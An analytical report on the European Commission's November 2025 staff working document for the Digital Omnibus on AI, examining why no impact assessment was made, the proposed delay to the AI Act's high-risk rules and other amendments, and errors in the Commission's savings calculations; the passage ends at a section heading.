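# The European Commission's staff working document on the Digital Omnibus on AI

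## How the Commission came to reopen the AI Act without an impact assessment, 2024 to November 2025

SWD(2025) 836 is a staff working document, a supporting analysis written by European Commission officials. The Commission, the executive body of the European Union, published it on 19 November 2025 with two proposals to simplify EU digital law. One, the Digital Omnibus on AI, would delay and ease parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The other, the Digital Omnibus, would amend laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity.

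The Commission normally carries out an impact assessment before making a proposal this important. This is a formal study that compares ways of reaching a goal and estimates the economic, social and environmental effects of each. The Commission did not do one for the AI proposal, so the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, had to use the staff working document as their evidence when turning the proposal into law. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

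### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. A company's obligations under it depend mostly on the purpose of its AI system. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk AI systems only if they meet strict requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, the marking of exams and parts of police work. Annex I lists EU product laws, for example on medical devices, machinery and toys, and AI that acts as a safety component of such a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety check.

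Limited-risk systems carry only transparency duties. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Commission's AI Office supervises separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many different tasks. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys reads the November 2025 proposal as leaving these tiers unchanged and dealing with timing and procedure.

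The legislators staggered the AI Act's start dates. The bans and the AI literacy obligation have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the literacy obligation, providers (the companies that develop AI systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them) had to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently. The rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Most of the rest, including the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the high-risk rules for Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The core of the law therefore did not yet apply when the Commission proposed its changes, and there was no experience of it to evaluate. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists the evaluation of the AI Act for 2029.

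The high-risk rules also depend on technical standards and national authorities. The Act's requirements are general (a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance), so European standards bodies write harmonised standards, at the Commission's request, that turn them into specifications engineers can test. If a provider follows these standards, its system gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies. The system must also pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Providers do this themselves for most Annex III uses, but many Annex I products must be assessed by an independent body, which a national authority has to designate first. Other national authorities enforce the rules once systems are on the market. By autumn 2025 the standards were late and some of the authorities were not yet in place, and this became the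 Commission's main argument for delaying the high-risk rules.

### What the EU expects before a proposal

The Commission has, in principle, the exclusive right to propose EU laws, so its preparatory work matters a great deal. In the 2016 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making with Parliament and the Council, it promised impact assessments for initiatives "expected to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts" and accepted that the items in its annual work programme would, as a general rule, come with one. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), which concerns four earlier proposals, quotes the relevant passage.

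The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), its internal manual for preparing laws, require officials to carry out an impact assessment if an initiative is likely to have significant impacts or entail significant spending, and if the Commission has a choice of policy options. A proposal with large effects but only one possible form therefore needs no assessment. The Commission later relied on this second condition.

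In the assessment, officials define the problem, how it would develop if the EU did nothing, and why the EU should be the one to act. They set objectives, identify options, estimate what each option would do and to whom, compare the options, and plan how to monitor the result. The report may run to 40 pages plus annexes. It must cover fundamental rights, small firms and competitiveness, and if officials consider an economic, social or environmental impact insignificant, they must say so explicitly. A public consultation of at least twelve weeks accompanies the assessment.

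The Regulatory Scrutiny Board then checks the draft. According to the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), the Board has a chair and eight other full-time members, four from inside the Commission and four from outside. They serve a single three-year term and may not take instructions. The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. If it is negative, the department has to revise its report. After two negative opinions, only the vice-president responsible for better regulation can let the proposal go ahead. The Commission publishes the Board's opinion after adopting the proposal, so Parliament and the Council can see where the Board found the analysis weak.

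The label "staff working document" reveals little about whether any of this happened, because the Commission publishes both impact assessments and their substitutes in this format. When a proposal should have an impact assessment but cannot get one, officials must produce an analytical document with the evidence and cost estimates within three months of the proposal. The Board does not review these documents, and the rules do not prescribe their contents, as the European Ombudsman observed. SWD(2025) 836 came out on the same day as the proposals, well within the three-month limit.

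The European Commission allows a department to skip a required assessment for good reasons, such as political urgency. The department needs approval in advance and must state the exception in the explanatory memorandum, the reasoned introduction that precedes the legal text of a proposal. The Commission describes its guidelines as internal instructions that create no legal commitments towards outsiders, but the Ombudsman holds that the Commission limited its own discretion by publishing them and must give sufficient reasons when it departs from them.

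### The simplification programme

The Commission reopened the AI Act as part of a much wider drive to cut regulation. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness in which he attributed part of the EU's weakness to the accumulation of rules. The Commission responded on 11 February 2025 with a programme called *A simpler and faster Europe*. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the programme aimed to reduce administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2029. This meant cutting recurring administrative costs by EUR 37.5 billion.

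The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives an initial estimate of EUR 297.2 million to EUR 433.2 million in savings from the AI amendments, which is about one per cent of the target.

The European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state or government, pressed the Commission to simplify EU law quickly. On 20 March 2025 it asked the Commission to keep "stress-testing" the body of EU law for things to simplify. On 26 June it asked for legislation that is simple by design, without weakening policy goals or high standards. On 23 October it called for further simplification packages "swiftly", and named digital rules among the subjects. By then the Commission had finished consulting, and the proposal was less than four weeks away.

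Parliament also wanted lighter rules, but in a resolution of 11 September 2025 it urged the Commission to prepare impact assessments for all legislative proposals (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament's research service). Niestadt also points out that the Commission had announced the digital package in its 2025 work programme. Under the 2016 agreement, an item in the work programme should normally come with an impact assessment.

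### Whom the Commission consulted

The first consultation ran from 9 April to 4 June 2025 and was mainly about the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more European organisations using AI, but it also asked about regulatory obstacles. It received 230 responses, including 90 from companies, 42 from EU citizens, 41 from business associations, 14 from NGOs and three from trade unions. Respondents often raised regulatory uncertainty, and 52 AI developers pointed to uncertainty about the scope and rules of the AI Act. This is evidence of a problem, but it does not show whether the remedy is to change the law or to give better guidance on it.

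The Commission put forward more specific ideas in its call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus, open from 16 September to 14 October. It received 512 responses according to the staff working document, or 513 according to the explanatory memorandum. Business associations sent 35.9% and companies 27.2%, together 63% of the total. NGOs sent 9.4%, trade unions 2.2% and consumer organisations 1.6%. Two thirds of the companies were small or medium-sized. About a quarter of all responses came from Belgium, presumably because so many European associations have offices in Brussels.

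AI was only one of the topics, and among the data rules, cookie banners and data protection drew the most comment. On the AI Act, respondents argued most about the starting date for high-risk systems. Businesses wanted to move it but disagreed on how. Some asked for a grace period, generally of one year, in which companies would comply voluntarily without penalties. Others asked for a full postponement until the harmonised standards were out, suggesting 6 to 24 months. A third group, prominently including medical device and machinery makers, preferred sectoral solutions, including different dates for different industries. Almost all the NGOs that responded opposed slowing the law down, as did some standards bodies and citizens, who warned that it would send a negative signal to companies about to invest in compliance. Small firms often asked for guidance, support tools and subsidised conformity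 assessments, and not necessarily for legal changes.

A separate panel of small firms, consulted from 4 September to 16 October, gave similar answers. It drew 106 responses, 34% of them from Greece and 38% from Poland or Spain, so it is weak evidence about small businesses across Europe. On the AI Act, the most common difficulty was uncertainty about which rules apply (30%), followed by access to standards, guidance and other compliance tools (18%). Asked what would help most, 33% chose templates and toolkits, 27% a contact point for free advice and 23% staff training.

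The only meeting about the AI Act in this series took place online on 16 September, the day the call for evidence opened, and lasted two and a half hours. At such meetings, which the Commission calls "reality checks", officials discuss how rules work in practice with a small group, mostly from business. Ten participants, whom the organisers had chosen from applicants, represented individual companies, and one presented the broader views of a business association. The organisers also invited two civil society organisations. Participants discussed preparations for August 2026 and experience with the AI literacy obligation and the bans, and gave figures for their compliance costs.

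The published summary attributes no view to either civil society organisation. At the equivalent meeting on cookies a day earlier, civil society participants challenged a business association's cost figure as unrepresentative, and the summary of that meeting records the challenge. The AI summary gives figures from one association and four companies and records no challenge to them.

Commissioners also held three "implementation dialogues" with stakeholders in 2025, on data policy, cybersecurity and data protection, but none on the AI Act. The Commission held bilateral meetings, discussed the package with member states in June and September, and surveyed companies in its AI Pact, a group that had pledged to comply early with parts of the Act.

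Niestadt calls the consultations "quite brief", but four weeks is the normal period for a call for evidence without a full public consultation, so the Commission kept to its own rules for that type of initiative. An impact assessment would have delayed the proposal, because a twelve-week consultation opened on 16 September would have closed on 9 December, nearly three weeks after the proposal appeared.

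### The Commission's reason

The European Commission briefly explained the lack of an impact assessment in the explanatory memorandum. It wrote that the amendments were "technical in nature" and would make it more efficient to implement rules the legislators had already agreed on. Its main reason was that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

The Commission took the position that the second half of the test in its guidelines was not met. On that view it needed no exception, and it did not invoke the one for urgent cases. Urgency might have been easier to defend, because in November 2025 only eight and a half months remained before the main high-risk rules were due to start, and a postponement after that date would have been of little use.

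The claim that there was nothing to compare is convincing for some of the amendments. One of them lets a testing body file a single application when it seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and it is hard to think of an alternative that would merit an impact assessment. But there were alternatives for the start of the high-risk rules. The Commission's own call for evidence had produced proposals for a pause in penalties, a postponement tied to standards and a phased start by sector, all of which could have been compared with keeping the existing dates. These options differ in what they would cost companies and in how long people would go without the Act's protections. There was also an alternative on AI literacy. The Commission proposed to replace the duty on companies with a task for itself and the member states, whereas participants in the September meeting had asked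 for more guidance on what level of literacy is sufficient.

The Commission expected the amendments not to affect fundamental rights, because they would not change which AI systems the Act covers or the substantive requirements for them. In an impact assessment, the Commission would have had to support that expectation with analysis, and the Board would have checked it. Instead, the Commission relied mainly on what it called "its own internal analysis" and based many of its estimates on the 2021 impact assessment for the original AI Act.

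## What the document says should change, and why

In about fifteen pages on the AI Act, the Commission argues that companies would soon have to follow the high-risk rules without the standards and authorities they need, and that only a change in the law could prevent this.

### Late standards and missing authorities

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. The legislators were still negotiating the Act at the time, so the Commission had to revise its request in June 2025 to match the final text. CEN and CENELEC then missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. Many member states also missed their deadline of 2 August 2025 for telling the Commission which authorities would enforce the Act and what penalties would apply.

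The two delays make each other worse. A company can comply without harmonised standards, but in some cases the Act lets only providers that follow the standards assess their own systems. A company that doesn't follow them then needs an independent assessor, and a member state cannot designate one until it has set up the responsible authority. The Commission expected some companies to postpone product launches as a result, or to pay more for an assessor in another country.

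Companies were also unsure how the AI Act fits with other EU laws. It applies alongside product safety law, the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Small firms named the GDPR as their main source of legal uncertainty. The Commission feared that uncertainty about how the laws fit together would discourage companies from using AI at all. Its remedy was mostly guidance, including guidelines on the GDPR that it was writing with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities.

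In the AI Pact survey, 75% of respondents complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% complained of delays to the standards. The European Commission acknowledges in its introduction to the document that stakeholders often wanted clearer explanations of the rules more than different rules. There were also "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the Act, so the case for changing the law rested largely on forecasts.

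### A start date tied to the standards

The most important proposed amendment would make the start of the high-risk rules depend on a European Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available. The rules would apply six months after the decision to Annex III uses and twelve months after it to AI in Annex I products. If the decision came late or not at all, the rules would start on fixed dates.

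| High-risk systems | Start date in the 2024 Act | Proposed start | Latest possible start | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The proposal links the start of the Annex III rules only loosely to the standards. To bring the rules forward, the Commission would have to take its decision before 2 June 2027. After that, the fixed date would apply even if there were still no standards, and companies would face the problem they had expected in August 2026. The Commission could also start the rules without harmonised standards, because the measures it has to confirm "may include" standards, common specifications (technical requirements the Commission adopts itself) or its own guidelines.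 The proposal does not define "adequate", so the Commission would be judging whether its own guidelines were good enough.

Six months may also be too short. According to Morrison Foerster, businesses consistently say they need at least twelve months to comply with a single standard, and the high-risk rules will involve many. Companies could start work from draft standards, but they would not know their deadline until the Commission made its decision. The Commission justified the longer period for Annex I products on the grounds that the original timetable also gave them more time.

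A later start would also let some systems avoid the high-risk rules permanently. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Commission made clear in the proposal that this exemption covers the whole type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones without certification. For example, under the 2024 timetable, a tool for sorting job applications launched in October 2027 would have to comply from its first day. If the Annex III rules started only in December 2027, it would not have to comply until its design changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

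### The other amendments

**Marking AI-generated content.** From 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Businesses told the Commission that adding this to existing systems would be expensive and technically difficult. The Commission proposed giving providers six more months, until 2 February 2027, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems would have to comply immediately.

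A company that outgrows the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise faces the rules for large ones. To make this change less abrupt, the Commission wanted to extend several of the smaller firms' advantages to small mid-caps, including a simpler form for technical documentation and lower maximum fines. It also wanted to let all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified quality management system, which the Act allows only for microenterprises.

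**AI literacy.** Parliament and the Council added the AI literacy obligation during the negotiations on the original Act, so the Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not cover it. Companies complained that they could not tell what a "sufficient" level of literacy was, and that authorities had wide discretion to decide. The Commission concluded that the obligation did not achieve its aim and caused serious compliance concerns. It proposed that the Commission and member states instead encourage companies to train their staff.

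The second half of that conclusion has better evidence than the first. In the AI Pact survey, 54% of respondents said that uncertainty about the obligation had caused them extra costs. The Commission had no measurements of whether staff understood AI any better, and the obligation had applied for less than ten months. The Commission pointed out that organisations using high-risk systems would still have to assign human oversight to trained people. But that duty is one of the high-risk rules it wanted to postpone, so for a time neither obligation would apply.

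**Registration.** A system used in an Annex III area can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and under the 2024 Act must then register the system in an EU database. The Commission considered registration an unjustified burden because these systems pose no significant risk. It proposed that providers should only document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. This argument depends on providers classifying their systems correctly. Without the register, authorities would find it harder to learn which systems providers had exempted, and so which assessments to request. The saving from removing registration is also the smallest of those the Commission calculated.

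**Supervision by the AI Office.** Many member states reported that they lacked the money and specialists to supervise AI, and 57% of respondents to the AI Pact survey expected fragmented supervision to be a problem. The Commission proposed that its AI Office alone should supervise systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model. Companies that build products on another company's model would remain under national supervision, as would AI in Annex I products. The AI Office would also take over supervision of AI in the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. The Commission expected the AI Office to supervise at least 230 systems based on general-purpose models, up to 100 more within platforms, and hundreds of smaller ones.

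**Sensitive data.** A developer may need to know the ethnicity of the people in a system's data to check whether the system treats ethnic groups differently. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of such sensitive data, but the AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need it to detect and correct bias. The Commission argued that other systems can discriminate too and proposed extending the exception to all AI systems and models. Developers would have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They would also have to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

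The explanation in the staff working document mentions only providers, but the European Commission's proposed legal text also covers deployers. The proposed text requires the use of the data to be "necessary", where the 2024 Act says "strictly necessary". Businesses had asked for this change of wording, but the document gives no reason for it.

The Commission also wanted to give providers more freedom in how they monitor high-risk systems after sale, and to let companies test AI in Annex I products under real conditions. The AI Office would be able to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. The Commission expected to open it in 2028.

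### Who wanted the delay

In the consultations, most businesses wanted more time, while NGOs feared that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Public authorities shared the businesses' concern about the timetable. Some standards bodies sided with the NGOs, although the main reason for a delay was that the standards were late. NGOs and trade unions also feared that amending the Act would weaken its protections. Because respondents valued legal certainty, few in any group wanted a major overhaul.

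The Commission recorded the objection about investment but did not answer it directly. Its fixed deadlines for the rules to take effect partly answer it, because companies can be sure the rules will eventually apply. But companies that had prepared for August 2026 would have spent the money early, while competitors that had waited would get up to 16 more months to comply. The Commission did not estimate how many companies had prepared and how many had waited.

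Small firms had asked more for guidance and support than for changes to the law, which larger companies prioritized. The Commission responded with a help desk and a website that collects guidance on the Act, and promised more guidelines. None of these required amending the Act. In the AI Pact survey, 72% of respondents chose a single platform for guidance and compliance tools as the most helpful thing the Commission could provide.

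### The argument on fundamental rights

In section 3.4 the Commission considers how the amendments would affect the wider benefits it expected from the AI Act in 2021. It concedes that a later start could delay the Act's expected contribution to rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. It weighs this against keeping the original dates, which in its view risked making the rules impossible to apply in practice or "extremely costly". That would restrict companies' freedom to conduct a business, which is also a right under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission concludes that the delay is proportionate.

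This conclusion depends on the prediction that the rules would be unworkable or extremely expensive without a delay. The Commission estimated from the AI Pact survey that compliance and verification would cost about 34% more on average without harmonised standards. That is a considerable increase, but it does not make the rules unworkable. The prediction is more convincing for systems that need an independent assessor, because a provider that cannot find one cannot legally sell its product. The Commission did not say how many systems this would affect.

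There is even less evidence on how the delay could harm people. The Commission did not estimate how many people would be subject to high-risk systems during the delay, or how often those systems might treat them unfairly. It also describes the effect purely as a postponement. Systems that reach the market before the later start date could escape the rules for years, and section 3.4 does not account for this.

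The document does not apply this reasoning consistently to safety. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on safety because the amendments would leave its scope and substantive requirements as they were. But the amendments would also leave these unchanged for fundamental rights, where the Commission accepted that timing mattered. The safety rules for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices could also start a year late.

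Section 3.4 also does not examine how the other amendments would affect rights, including the wider use of sensitive data and the end of registration for exempted systems. The European Commission left even the concession about delay out of the explanatory memorandum.

The Commission compared its proposed postponement only with no postponement. A proportionality test in EU law normally also requires checking whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim. Such a measure could have been the one-year pause in penalties that some businesses had suggested, a shorter delay, or a postponement only for systems that need an independent assessor. The Commission also did not explain why the Annex III rules might need to be delayed by as long as 16 months.

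## How the document calculates the savings

The Commission lacked reliable figures on what the AI Act cost companies, so it did not estimate the savings from most of its amendments. For the other five, it used cost estimates from its 2021 impact assessment, company statistics from Eurostat (the EU's statistical office), answers to its AI Pact survey, and assumptions where data was missing.

| Amendment | Formula | Where the inputs come from | Saving per year |
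|---|---|---|---|
| Later start of the high-risk rules | 34% × (EUR 100–500 million + EUR 100 million) | AI Pact survey for the 34%; 2021 impact assessment for the costs | EUR 68–204 million |
| AI literacy | 1.65 million companies × 13.5% × EUR 1,000 | Eurostat for the companies and the share using AI; the EUR 1,000 is an assumption | EUR 222.75 million |
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × 25% × EUR 8,000 | Commission and Eurostat data for the companies; 2021 impact assessment for the EUR 8,000; the 25% is an assumption | EUR 2.5 million |
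| No registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × EUR 40 | Eurostat for companies and wages; assumptions for the rest | EUR 148,500 |
| Supervision by the AI Office | (117 − 55) posts × EUR 60,000 | Commission estimates | About EUR 3.7 million, for public authorities |
| Total | | | EUR 297.2–433.2 million |

The later start and AI literacy account for about 98% of the total savings, and the other three items account for the remaining 2% or so.

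### The AI Pact survey

The Commission ran the survey from 16 to 30 September 2025 and received 44 replies. Nearly half the respondents (48.84%) had more than 750 employees. The rest split evenly between companies with fewer than 10 employees and companies with 10 to 249. These shares add up to 100%, so no respondent reported having between 250 and 749 employees, the range typical of small mid-caps.

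The questions were multiple choice, and respondents chose which sections to answer, so any one percentage may be based on well under 44 companies. The Commission chose this group because its members had already started to comply and could report real costs. That is a sensible reason, but companies that volunteer to comply early are not typical, and like any other business they had an interest in lighter rules.

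### The cost of complying without standards

In 2021 the Commission estimated that providers of high-risk systems would pay a maximum of between EUR 100 million and EUR 500 million a year to comply, plus about EUR 100 million for verification. Both figures assumed that harmonised standards would exist. In the survey, the Commission asked how much compliance costs would rise without them. Of the respondents, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure.

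From these answers the Commission derived an average increase of 34%. It did not show its working, but the midpoints of the bands reproduce the result:

0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 = 34

The average is 34% only if the top band counts as exactly 80% and the companies that gave no figure count as expecting no increase. Both choices lower the average, so the Commission was cautious on this point. Without the 40% of companies that gave no figure, the average would be about 57%, and the yearly saving would be EUR 113 million to EUR 340 million.

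The larger weakness is that few companies appear to have answered the question. The Commission did not publish the number, but with at most 44 respondents, it can be inferred from the decimals in the three percentages to be either 15 or 30. If it was 15, nine companies gave a figure, and the three in the top band contributed almost half of the 34%.

The costs the Commission applied the 34% to are also uncertain. The 2021 impact assessment priced the Commission's original proposal, which Parliament and the Council later changed. It estimated the cost of a high-risk system at around EUR 10,000 at most, plus EUR 3,000 to EUR 7,500 for verification in some cases. At the September meeting on the AI Act, a business association estimated EUR 100,000 for every high-risk project. It also quoted EUR 25,000 for integrating a high-risk system bought from someone else, and EUR 150,000 for its compliance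 costs so far. One company had ten people working on the AI Act, another estimated 20, and a third had assigned two, half its legal team.

The figures from the meeting are unverified and come from interested parties, and the meeting summary does not give the companies' sizes. But they are far above the 2021 estimates. To calculate the registration saving, the Commission counted up to 7,425 companies that might provide high-risk systems. If each spent EUR 100,000 on a single system, the total would be EUR 742.5 million, more than the EUR 600 million at the top of the 2021 range. The Commission included the meeting's figures in an annex but used none of them in its calculations.

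The most serious problem with this saving is that the Commission counted it as a recurring yearly amount through 2029, although it proposed to delay the rules by at most 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products. The delay saves no money in 2029, because once the rules start, either the standards exist and the extra cost disappears anyway, or they do not exist and companies have to pay it after all.

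Three years at the upper estimate come to EUR 612 million. Sixteen months at the same rate come to EUR 272 million, EUR 340 million less. A company that had built its own solution in 2026 might have kept paying for it after the standards arrived, which would extend the saving somewhat, but the Commission did not argue this. A delay also lets companies put off the ordinary costs of complying, not just the extra ones, until the rules apply, but the Commission left this saving out.

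### The EUR 1,000 for AI literacy

AI literacy is the largest single item at both ends of the range. According to Eurostat, 13.5% of the 1.65 million EU companies with ten or more employees use AI, or about 222,750 companies. The Commission assumed that the AI literacy obligation costs each of them up to EUR 1,000 a year on top of what they would spend on training anyway.

No source gives the figure of EUR 1,000. In the AI Pact survey, 36.11% of respondents put the extra cost at up to EUR 10,000 a year and 16.67% at EUR 10,000 to EUR 50,000. Another 2.78% chose the next band, apparently EUR 50,000 to EUR 100,000, and 8.33% said more than EUR 100,000. Applied to these answers, the method that yields the 34% for missing standards would give an average of about EUR 17,000, even if every company that named no figure were counted as zero. At the September meeting, one company reported spending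 EUR 100,000 to EUR 150,000 on literacy training that it had mostly developed itself. Another had received quotes of EUR 70,000 to EUR 100,000 from outside providers.

The Commission gave reasons for using EUR 1,000 per company rather than EUR 17,000. Training costs more in companies with more staff, and large companies were overrepresented in the survey. Many companies also train their staff without any legal duty, so only the additional expense should count. These are good reasons to reject EUR 17,000, but they do not show that the figure should be EUR 1,000. The saving would be EUR 111 million at EUR 500 per company and EUR 445.5 million at EUR 2,000, which is more than the Commission's upper estimate for all five amendments together.

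It is also unclear what the EUR 1,000 pays for, because the Commission did not distinguish legal advice and record-keeping from training that companies would otherwise not provide. Companies can cut legal advice and record-keeping without their staff knowing less about AI. If they cut training, employees learn less, and a full calculation would subtract the value of that lost learning from the savings.

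The savings estimate also did not subtract the cost of the replacement measure, under which the Commission and the member states would encourage training. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a policy paper from a Berlin think tank, says they are unlikely to be able to do this meaningfully without extra spending.

The Commission left companies with fewer than ten employees out of its count, although the AI literacy obligation also covered them, and this lowers the estimated saving. It also calculated that the saving would reach EUR 1.24 billion if 75% of companies used AI in 2030, the target set in the EU's Digital Decade programme. This figure applies the same EUR 1,000 per company to a larger number of companies.

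### The three smaller savings

Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to EUR 150 million or assets of up to EUR 129 million, and the EU has nearly 38,000 of them, according to EU Transition Pathways' *Commission proposes simplification measures* (2025). To find out how many would benefit from simpler documentation, the Commission assumed that 41% use AI (the Eurostat figure for large companies), that a third of those also develop it, and that about 10% of the developers have high-risk systems. These assumptions do not produce its figure of 1,250 companies:

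38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.10 ≈ 520

The calculation gives 520 companies at 10% and only about 780 even at 15%, the top of the Commission's range. With 520 companies, the saving falls from EUR 2.5 million to about EUR 1 million.

The same method does reproduce another of the Commission's figures, the roughly 7,000 small and medium-sized companies that would gain a simplified quality management system. The Commission put no value on that change, although it would reach many more companies than the change it did value. *Digital Package*, the Commission's set of questions and answers, adds the two groups and attributes all 8,250 companies to the extension of benefits to small mid-caps.

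The Commission's press release differs much more from the staff working document. CDE Almería's *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions*, a copy of the release on a Spanish university's website, gives the savings from the simplifications for smaller companies as "at least €225 million per year". That is 90 times the EUR 2.5 million in the staff working document. The press release probably includes the EUR 222.75 million in savings from AI literacy, because adding the two amounts gives EUR 225.25 million.

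To estimate the savings on registration, the Commission started with the 222,750 companies that use AI. It again assumed that a third develop AI and that 10% of those have high-risk systems, and that at most a fifth of these could claim an exemption. That leaves 1,485 companies, each needing two and a half hours at EUR 40 an hour to register. The arithmetic is correct, but the Commission treated the result as a yearly cost. A provider registers itself once and then enters each system it develops, so the cost recurs only if companies keep bringing out new exempted systems.

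The Jacques Delors Centre objects that without the register, authorities could face higher enforcement costs and consumers would find it harder to get information. Very little extra enforcement would cancel the saving of EUR 148,500, which would pay for about two and a half supervisory posts across the whole EU at the Commission's figure of EUR 60,000 a year per post.

The Commission estimated that if national authorities supervised the AI systems it wanted to move to the AI Office, ten member states would need at least ten specialists each and the other 17 at least one each, for a total of 117 full-time equivalents. The AI Office would need 55, so the EU would save 62. In the text, however, the Commission gives a figure of 53 new posts, 50 for enforcement and three for the regulatory sandbox, and does not explain the difference. With 53 posts, the saving would be EUR 3.84 million.

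The Commission used the same cost of EUR 30 an hour for posts at the AI Office and in national authorities. If a post at the AI Office cost more than about EUR 128,000 a year, centralising supervision would save no money. Centralising supervision might still be worthwhile, because the specialists are scarce and companies would deal with one authority instead of 27.

### How the total reached EUR 5 billion

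The figure that the Commission publicised most covers both proposals and only the savings for businesses. In Annex II of the staff working document, it adds up one-off savings of EUR 1.044 billion, almost all from an exemption for custom-made cloud services, and recurring savings of up to EUR 1.336 billion a year. It assumes that both laws apply from early 2027 and counts three full years:

EUR 1.044 billion + 3 × EUR 1.336 billion = EUR 5.05 billion

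Changes to the cookie banner rules make up about three fifths of the yearly savings. The AI amendments make up about a third, or EUR 429 million a year, and about a quarter of the EUR 5.05 billion. The Commission counted a further EUR 1 billion in savings for public authorities by 2029, about 1% of it from AI supervision.

Where the Commission had estimated a range, it used the upper end. With the lower ends, the yearly saving is EUR 1.185 billion and the total is EUR 4.6 billion. "Up to EUR 5 billion" is therefore the correct description, and the Commission used it in Annex II and in its news article *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). But in the conclusion of the staff working document, it wrote "at least EUR 5 billion". In its questions and answers, the Commission called the whole EUR 5 billion "one-off savings", although about four fifths of it is recurring.

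By late 2026, the European Commission listed the yearly saving on its website as EUR 1.2 billion, which matches the sum of the lower ends of the ranges. The Digital Omnibus, which accounts for about three quarters of the EUR 5 billion, was still before Parliament and the Council, so the assumption that it would apply from early 2027 had become hard to defend.

Correcting only the duration of the delay saving, from three years to 16 months, would lower the upper total to about EUR 4.7 billion. The effect on the AI part is much greater, because literacy provides nearly all of the yearly saving that remains after the delay ends.

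### The missing costs

The Commission argued that its total was more likely too low than too high, because it could not reliably estimate the savings from several measures, including more flexible monitoring after sale, wider testing and the extra time for marking AI-generated content. It expected adaptation costs to be limited because the amendments were "targeted". The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, accepted the estimate and argued that projected savings of up to EUR 5 billion show how heavy the burden is.

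The Jacques Delors Centre makes the most detailed criticism of the savings estimates. The Commission said it had carried out a cost-benefit analysis, but the think tank finds that it analysed only savings and did not weigh them against costs for any amendment. The think tank notes that, under the Commission's own Better Regulation Toolbox, officials should assess indirect costs and benefits alongside savings so that the savings "do not reduce regulatory benefits".

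The largest item missing from the calculation is the harm that faulty systems may do to people during the delay, for example by wrongly rejecting them for a job or a loan, though this would have been difficult to price.

The Commission also left out the companies that had already prepared for August 2026. They can't recover what they have spent whether or not the law changes, but the Jacques Delors Centre notes that they may now have to pay again to adjust. The amendment may therefore cost some companies money, which the Commission's total doesn't subtract from the savings.

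Martens (2025), an economist who wants lighter AI rules, also doubts that the proposal would cut costs. In *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens argues that the proposal would create new uncertainty for investors. The AI Act already required some two dozen guidelines and implementing acts, and the Commission promised more guidelines. Martens expects these to take years and to be out of date when they arrive. Martens gives no figures, and many small firms had asked for guidance. But legal uncertainty was one of the costs the Commission set out to reduce, and if Martens is right, some of the savings it expected but could not put a figure on would become costs.

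Parliament's internal market committee commissioned a study of both proposals, *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026). The study repeats the Commission's estimate without recalculating it, but recommends that Parliament ask for better evidence on each major amendment, including how much different types of companies and authorities would save. The published figures cannot show this for AI literacy, because the Commission assigned the same EUR 1,000 to a company with ten employees as to one with ten thousand.

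## The dispute over the missing assessment and the law adopted in 2026

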